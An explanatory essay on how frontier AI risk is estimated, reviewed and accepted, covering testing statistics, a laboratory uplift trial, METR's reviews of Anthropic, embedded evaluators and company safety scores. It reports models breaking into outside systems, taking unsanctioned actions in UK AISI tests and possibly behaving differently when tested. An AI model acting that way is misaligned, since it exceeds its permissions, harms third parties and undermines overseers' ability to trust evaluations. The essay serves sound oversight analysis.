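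Three hundred failures a day might be tolerable if each one is a clumsy edit to someone's code, but not if each one is a break-in at another company. The most serious failures have to be the rarest, which makes them the hardest to rule out by testing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never went for the tempting targets in its test. That is good news, but if the company ran the test 300 times, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

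Most real tests provide weaker evidence than the rule suggests. A developer might reach 10,000 tests by running 100 scenarios 100 times each. If the model tends to do the same thing on every run of a scenario, this is closer to 100 independent tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model. But customers connect models to their own tools, give them tasks that last for days and make requests that no tester thought of. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. That rate does not apply to a model running with its safeguards. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them,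 and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety argument that this may be more common than the company believes.

Tests of a model's abilities have a different weakness: a model can fail one and still have the ability. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, a model that fails to write a working attack may have had too few attempts, too little computing time or poor tools. And if the tasks are too easy, testers can't tell how much more the model could do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing more hard tasks. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

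Developers can also search the records of what their models have done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four serious incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

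Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million, but this isn't a failure rate, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's earlier, narrower search missed the transcripts containing the fourth one, and the company found them only while collecting records to share with METR.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

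For misuse, the useful thing to measure is how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm. A randomized trial can measure this on a harmless version of the task. The largest so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody taught them laboratory technique or told them which materials to use. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Its five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people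 completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. That range is more than a hundred times wider than the 0.1 percentage points by which the invented epidemic example allowed a model to raise the success rate on one laboratory procedure.

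There were signs that the models helped a little. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that just missed the usual level of statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to measure.

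With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they found, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The result is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. If newer models make fewer of these mistakes, they could remove the obstacle that stopped most people. Users may also get better at working with models. In the trial, 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial is also weak evidence about experts. Anthropic's scenario for new weapons involves a team with recent PhDs, who would notice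 many of the errors that misled a student.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a criminal. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the tasks were simpler than the real ones. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial is better evidence about the tests developers usually run. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written questions about laboratory problems, yet novices with those models finished the whole sequence no more often than novices without them. A developer that relied on written questions alone would probably have overestimated the danger from novices that year. A capability threshold based on such questions was therefore cautious at the time, though it could become less cautious as models get better at guiding novices.

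### Misalignment and METR's review

Nobody has a comparable trial for misalignment, so a developer has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence, as Anthropic does in its August *Risk Report*. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. If they did, it considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also considers the models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

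Anthropic supports its judgment that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims. They draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and its tests of their alignment. Each claim alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose a sceptic starts at even odds that a system is unsafe, and each piece alone would cut the odds to 1 to 4 (20%). Four independent pieces would cut them to 1 to 256 (about 0.4%). But if all four depend on models behaving normally when people test them, a model that behaves differently under testing could undermine them all. Together they would then be worth little more than one piece, and the probability would be closer to 20%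 than to 0.4%.

METR's researchers accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but were not convinced by its case for alignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and covered only the internal version of the report.

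It matters a great deal which reason someone has for thinking the risk is low. For a catastrophe of this kind, a model has to be misaligned and able to cause one, and the safeguards have to fail. Suppose the safeguards would fail 40% of the time. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

| Chance that the model is dangerously misaligned | Risk if there is a 10% chance that it is capable enough | Risk if there is a 90% chance that it is capable enough |
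|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 1.2% | 10.8% |

If one person puts the chance of misalignment at 5% and another puts it at 30%, their estimates of the risk differ by one percentage point when the model is probably not capable enough, and by nine points when it probably is. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree about the risk from the models of July 2026 while disagreeing about how well Anthropic can detect misalignment, but they would find it much harder to agree about a more capable model.

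Capability is also getting harder to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a good deal of unpublished evidence by then. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic left out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Two groups of specialists with access to company records could not say with confidence whether a model had passed the threshold, even though capability is supposed to be easier to measure than risk.

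Reviewers sometimes rely on evidence that an official deciding whether to allow a release would not have. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this judgment because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Turning evidence into a probability

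To turn a test score or trial result into an estimate of risk, analysts divide an attack into steps and estimate each step with and without AI, much as in the invented epidemic example. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a criminal group that attacks small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI could help the group collect email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages.

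Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups each make 100 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The annual loss is 50 × 100 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attacks per group to 200 and the success rate to 3%, the annual loss becomes 60 × 200 × 0.03 × $200,000 = $72 million, an increase of $52 million.

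Analysts can get some of the numbers for the world without AI from historical records, but they mostly have to ask experts about the effect of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone to give a best guess and a range. The experts then discuss their estimates and make new ones, which the analysts combine. Estimating alone first makes it harder for a confident or senior expert to sway the others, and the discussion lets experts share important facts that others may not know.

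*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such estimates to connect scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, with the steps of an attack. It represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. A computer can then repeatedly draw a value for every uncertain quantity and calculate the total loss, which gives a range of losses instead of a single figure. The researchers asked a panel of people and a simulated panel of language models for estimates. Models can easily be asked thousands of times, but they learned from much of the same text, so agreement among them may only reflect a shared mistake.

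The width of the final range depends on how uncertain each step is. Suppose each of the four numbers in the ransomware example with AI could be three times too high or too low. If every error went in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, four equal, independent uncertainties combine into one that is √4, or two, times as wide, so the total could be too high or too low by a factor of about 3², or nine. The estimated $72 million loss would then become a range from about $8 million to $650 million. With nine such steps, the factor would be 27 in each direction.

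Those calculations also assume that the experts' ranges are about right, which people can seldom check. The laboratory trial made a check possible. Before it reported, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast that 12% of participants without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasts were about twice the actual figure for the group without AI and about five times the actual figure for the group with it, and the forecasters expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear in the trial.

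In this case the experts overestimated how dangerous AI was. One trial with nine successes isn't enough to conclude that experts always overestimate the danger, and the trial's designers underestimated how many novices would manage to grow cells. But the forecasters had a well-defined question about an event a few months away. There is less reason to trust an estimate of how often terrorists will use AI to start an epidemic, and nobody has ever been able to check such an estimate against events.

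Some companies and regulators respond to this difficulty by describing risk in words. The EU's Code of Practice accepts a risk estimate expressed as a score such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and severity, or a probability distribution. A single number can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, as Ziosi and colleagues warn. The same problem is less obvious with a word like "moderate", which may mean 1% to its author and 10% to its reader. Publishing a range, with the reasons for its upper and lower limits, at least lets critics find the step they disagree with.

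Like a safety case, even a good range covers only the scenarios its analysts considered. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a danger such as AI-assisted hacking may involve many scenarios that affect one another. If analysts model three ways to attack a hospital and criminals find a fourth, the estimate will be too low even if the experts answered carefully.

### Several risks and one verdict

Developers release a model as a whole, so they have to combine their risk estimates for hacking, biological threats, loss of control and other dangers into a single decision. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly treat each danger separately and often don't explain how to combine the results.

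Whether a model passes can depend on whether a regulator limits the risk from each danger or the total. Suppose one model has an expected annual loss of $40 million from each of four dangers, or $160 million in total. Another has an expected annual loss of $100 million from hacking and $5 million from each of the other three, or $115 million in total. Only the first model passes if the regulator allows $50 million for any one danger, but only the second passes if it allows $150 million in total.

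Risks are also harder to add up when they have a common cause. Suppose the filter for hacking requests and the filter for biology requests each have a 1% chance of failing badly. The chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently, but 1 in 100 if any jailbreak that defeats one also defeats the other. Some dangers also arise only from a combination. The models that broke into Hugging Face needed both the ability to hack and a willingness to go beyond their instructions, and an assessor who looked at only one would have missed how bad the combination was.

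Some industries follow a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets a company accept an increase in one risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction in another. OpenAI could have used this principle to argue that Astra's better behaviour made up for its being harder to monitor. But nobody has a common unit for comparing behaviour with ease of monitoring. The principle also works badly when different people bear the two risks, as they would if a model halved its discrimination against job applicants but doubled its help to hackers.

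Deaths, financial losses, privacy violations and unfair treatment are hard to measure on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. There is good reason to think it should when the danger is catastrophic, because a low risk of fraud does not help the victims of an epidemic. A regulator could set a separate limit for each catastrophic danger, and a limit on the total for harms that it can reasonably measure in the same unit. The separate limits would stop a company from offsetting an extreme danger against minor improvements. The limit on the total would exclude a model that comes just under every separate limit but whose combined harms exceed the total allowed.

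### What each standard can do with poor estimates

Some release decisions are clear even when risk estimates are very uncertain. Suppose a government allows a model to add at most one billion-dollar cyberattack every 1,000 years, and its estimates could be nine times too high or too low. A model estimated to add one attack every 20,000 years meets the limit even if the true risk is nine times higher, and one estimated to add an attack every 50 years exceeds it even if the true risk is nine times lower. For estimates between about one attack in 9,000 years and one in 110, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. That range is wide, and the most capable models may often fall inside it.

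A developer's own framework can use evidence that reveals little about absolute risk. OpenAI's test with the tempting targets doesn't predict how often a customer's model will misbehave, but the large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's and GPT-6 Astra's results is good evidence that Astra is safer in similar situations. Such comparisons are useful for choosing between models, but less useful for deciding whether the safer one is safe enough to release.

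Testing can show with reasonable certainty that a system's failure rate is below a given level, though it can't prove that the system will never cause harm. A developer whose system passed 30,000 realistic tests without a failure could claim a failure rate below one in 10,000. In a limited release with 50,000 uses a day, that would mean at most five failures a day, and staff could perhaps examine every one. In a general release with a million uses a day, it would mean up to 100. The same evidence could therefore be enough for the limited release but not for the general one.

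An outside body can use its judgement where the risk can't be calculated, and it can also set conditions under which its approval expires. If reviewers accept a model mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, their approval should lapse when the developer gives the model much better tools or uses it to train a successor.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem for weighing benefits against risks than for the other approaches, because both quantities being compared are uncertain. If the expected harm is between $8 million and $650 million and the benefit is between $50 million and $500 million, the comparison doesn't show which is larger. It can still show which uncertainties are worth reducing. In the earlier example, the decision switched at an attack costing $40 billion. A developer that is confident the cost is below $10 billion doesn't need a more exact figure and should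 spend its time on something else.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Larger laboratory trials would help most with biological misuse. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Recording how far each person gets would give more information from the same number of people, especially when almost nobody finishes. Trials would also have to run more or less continuously. The 2025 trial ended in August, and developers had released newer models by the time its results appeared the following February. At least some trials should include trained biologists.

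A developer that searches records of real use for incidents needs to know how many its searches miss. It could plant 1,000 realistic fake incidents in the logs and count how many the search finds. If the search finds 900 of them and also finds nine real incidents, there were probably about ten real incidents in total. To calculate a rate, the developer would also have to count the occasions on which the model could have caused such an incident.

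A limited release can provide data that testing can't. If people use a model a million times a day, a month gives 30 million uses, which is the number needed under the rule of three for a rate of one in ten million. This works for failures that are small, visible and reversible, but not for measuring the chance of an epidemic.

Misalignment needs different measurements. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic investigate more deeply whether its models recognise tests and whether they hide misaligned reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that deeper access allowed METR to bound the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects. METR now considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising for this danger than assessing one model on the day of its release.

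Expert estimates would be more useful if someone checked how accurate each expert had been. Before each trial or major release, a regulator could ask the same experts to predict results that will be known within months, such as how many novices will finish a laboratory task or how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find. It could then give more weight to those who had done well. Good short-term forecasters may still be wrong about catastrophes, but a panel that predicted five times too many novices would finish would at least learn something about its errors.

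No test of a model can show how many people will seriously attempt a biological attack, and the result in the hypothetical epidemic example depended on that number. Police and intelligence agencies could help by giving developers or a regulator an estimated range for it without revealing individual cases.

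## Who can be trusted, and who has the right, to accept the risk

A surgeon can estimate the chance that an operation will kill a patient much better than the patient can, but the patient decides whether to have it. Arguments about who should accept the risk from an AI model often confuse the ability to judge a risk with the right to accept it. Past decisions can help settle whose judgement is reliable. They are less help in settling who has to consent, because a developer could judge every risk correctly and still have no right to impose those risks on other people.

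### How outsiders score the developers

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

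All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used terms such as "severe" without explaining how they would measure them. Most scored close to zero on searching for dangers that nobody has listed yet. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Seven scored 0% on internal audit.

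A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision. The best existing governance practices add up to 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Immature science doesn't explain that gap, because a company can appoint a risk officer without any new research. In risk analysis, the best practices add up to only 39%, which is consistent with how hard AI risks are to measure.

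These scores are based on written promises, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly, and Anthropic's 34% doesn't show how safe it is compared with an airline. The scores also compare a young industry with much older ones, as the SaferAI researchers acknowledge.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

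| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. The reviewers called the existing attempts "entirely inadequate".

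The institute campaigns on AI risk and chose the reviewers, who could weight the indicators as they liked. It also keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. SaferAI ranked Anthropic first too, which is some reassurance, but both groups relied heavily on the same public documents. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index before the Hugging Face break-in and all the Astra decisions, which are more informative about OpenAI than most of what the reviewers saw.

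The index recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff widely used a model. OpenAI's November rules require a review at that point. The Hugging Face incident probably influenced the change more than OpenAI's C grade did, but the company did fix a weakness that outsiders had pointed out.

### Promises kept, weakened and missed

Developers have kept some demanding promises. OpenAI applied its own Critical threshold to GPT-6 Astra and delayed parts of the model's development and release. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though no published rule required this. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and it announced the first such team about a month later.

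Companies have also missed simple commitments. In February 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised to publish with important new models. It published one weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental, although paying customers could already use the model.

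The most important promises AI companies made were to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges. One of its reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost". The same four companies once banned military uses of their models and have gradually reversed those bans.

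Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That is a reasonable defence of its new policy, but it does little to show that its earlier promise to pause was reliable. Anthropic already had competitors when it made that promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters mainly when competitors continue. The company did at least announce and explain the change, whereas SaferAI found that some other frameworks had become weaker without any clear justification.

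These cases are too few to support a firm rule, but they show a pattern. Companies have kept promises that delayed one product by weeks, and weakened promises that could have lost them their position in the industry. It would be unwise to rely on a developer's word when that position is at stake, even if its leaders are sincere.

A company can also reach the right conclusion through a bad argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The same reasoning might fail with a more capable model, so the correct conclusion in this case doesn't show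 that a company can be trusted to judge its own risks.

Knowledge inside a company also does not always reach the people who need it. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) recounts OpenAI's acknowledgment that one of its teams noticed an agent from the Hugging Face experiment reaching the internet in May, before the break-in in July. The case for letting developers judge their own systems depends on how much they know, but in this instance that knowledge did not prevent the harm.

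### Evaluators inside the companies

If developers have the knowledge to judge a model's risks but lack independence, one solution is to let independent outsiders examine the evidence from inside the company. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model, and an outsider can't learn that by sending the model test questions.

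METR had a more limited arrangement in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. In September, Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Six METR staff now have that access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they use Anthropic laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

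METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that they set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

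Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to check whether OpenAI's alignment tests work. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

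| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's risk assessors do | Its assessments, and its opinion of any redactions | Redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Scope; redactions; whether to confirm what staff say |
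| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model from one training run, with test and monitoring records | Its findings | Scope; redactions; requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents | A report covering released models only | Approval of staff; extra access; redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings as the work progresses | Scope; redactions; requests for delay |

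None of these evaluators can stop a release.

The OpenAI agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers who thought the programme as a whole fell short too. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but notes that Altman's promise went further. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the company may still keep that promise.

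Transluce may examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public.

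Apollo has a different restriction. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers still wouldn't know what was missing.

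OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, because criminals could use the details. It makes less sense for findings about poor management, which are not dangerous to reveal. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in eleven weeks, so a long delay could mean the public reads about a model only after the company has replaced it.

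### What the evaluators had to leave out

In its first report from inside Anthropic, in November, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. For its earlier work with four companies, METR could say that, with a few noted exceptions, nobody had removed anything important to its conclusions.

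Even a narrow category of secrets can contain most of the important evidence. The report was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and competitors could probably learn how to do the same from the best evidence of it. Publishing that evidence might even increase the danger, since a faster race leaves everyone less time for safety work. But if it stays secret, readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

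Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions do make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off the company is still assessing.

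Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would address most of Anthropic's stated concern, because a committee can read a document without passing it to competitors. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but a law could reduce that worry by setting penalties for them, as laws already do for officials who handle trade secrets.

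### Independence and authority

Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the job.

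Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent and says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. That addresses financial conflicts of interest but not friendships. METR has published several things that were surely unwelcome to Anthropic, including its criticism of the staff survey and its disclosure of the redactions. An evaluator that only said what Anthropic wanted would probably have left these out. Still, outsiders can't know whether METR has softened a finding to protect its access, and it would be easier to trust if a law guaranteed that access.

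Even a fully independent evaluator can only report what it finds. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to tell people outside the company about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems evaluators find, and clear responsibility for fixing them.

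The comparison with banks supports her, because a bank examiner works for a public agency that can order the bank to change what it does. If METR found that Anthropic's monitors missed half of all serious misbehaviour, it could publish the finding and hope that customers, investors or lawmakers reacted, but Anthropic could go on releasing models in the meantime. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

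Embedded evaluators improve the information behind a release decision without changing who makes it. This helps a lot if developers' mistakes come mostly from overlooking risks, but only a little if developers see the risks and accept them because of competition.

### Whether governments would judge better

A government agency doesn't profit from selling the model, and it can order a company to hand over evidence. But in 2026 the American government gave people several reasons to doubt its judgement.

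A government agency needs its own experts to judge the risk of an AI system, because it provides little check on a developer if it depends on that company to explain the evidence. In April the newsletter Transformer titled an issue *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. CAISI's troubles that spring left few people in the US government who could check a developer's work. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire capable testers, but it has no power to approve releases.

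Political pressure is harder to fix. The Future of Life Institute recounts that before the government withdrew Fable, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The company was worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Officials had a safety reason for withdrawing Fable, and the earlier dispute doesn't prove that they were influenced by it. But they published no criteria for the decision, so outsiders can't rule out that influence. Pressure can also favour release, for instance if a government badly wants its companies to stay ahead of China's.

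A regulator can also come to see things as the industry does. The best-known recent example is the Boeing 737 Max. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing underestimated how dangerous a fault in a new flight-control system could be, and the regulator did not catch the mistake. Two crashes killed 346 people. Aviation had a strict numerical limit and required an outside body to approve the aircraft, but checking the limit and granting approval both depended on the manufacturer's assessment.

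AI companies are already helping to write the rules they would have to follow. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, carried by Global News, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain by warning about their own systems in September. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act and published principles for the people who assess it. Hassabis expects AI companies to provide most of the money for his standards body. Some of this is unavoidable, since the companies employ most of the experts. It would be more worrying if they also supplied all the evidence and hired people who left the regulator.

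Most of these problems have ordinary remedies. An agency can have its own testers, publish its reasons and give its leaders fixed terms so that a president can't easily dismiss them. It can bar officials from joining a company they have just regulated. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and the public could reasonably ask for at least as much from a regulator. A badly run agency could still be worse than a careful company, so the case for government judgement depends on building a good agency.

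### How a record could settle the dispute over reliability

One way to find out whether companies, evaluators or agencies judge risk best is to record their predictions. Before each release, all three could estimate the probability that the model will cause a serious incident within six months, using the same definition of "serious". An independent office could keep the estimates sealed and publish them later.

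Suppose that before each release, a company estimates a 1% chance of an incident and an agency estimates 10%. If the releases are independent, the chance of 30 passing without an incident is 74% under the company's estimate (0.99³⁰) and about 4% under the agency's (0.9³⁰). That record would favour the company's estimate by about 17 to 1. Three incidents in the 30 releases would strongly favour the agency's.

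Checking estimates against the record doesn't work for the rarest disasters. If the company puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 per release and the agency puts it at 1 in 1,000, the chance of 30 releases without a disaster is 99.7% by the company's estimate and 97% by the agency's. Thirty safe releases would therefore barely help people tell which estimate is better, although one is ten times the other. People would have to judge the estimates by the reasons behind them and by how much the person making each one stood to gain from a low figure.

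A similar register could cover promises. Each company would list what it has committed to do, by when, and under what conditions it may change its mind. An outside body would then record whether the company kept its commitments. This would help people distinguish companies that revise a rule because they have learned something from those that revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. The register would take several years to build up. Because companies change leaders and owners, a good record would be only partial evidence of how a company will handle its next hard decision.

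### Why consent is a separate question

If the sealed predictions showed that one developer was the best judge of risk in the world, it would make sense to ask that developer for estimates, but the developer would still have to choose whose losses to accept.

A filter might block 99% of criminals' requests for hacking help but also refuse 5% of honest questions from programmers. A looser setting might block only 95% of the criminals' requests but refuse 1% of the honest questions. Five times as many criminal requests would get through, and programmers would get a fifth as many needless refusals. Tests can measure all four rates, but they can't determine how much extra danger a hospital should bear to make programmers' work easier.

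Critics call limits on risk political because every limit contains a choice of this kind. Domino and Weedon argue that the definition of risk contains one too, since risk can look like an objective fact about a model even though people have decided which dangers to list, test for and reduce. In their view, a company that treats AI risk as a technical property of models gives priority to technical fixes and leaves less room for questions of rights, accountability and remedy. The measurements can still be accurate. A test can correctly show whether a model helps people make weapons, even though somebody chose to run that test before testing whether the model treats job applicants fairly.

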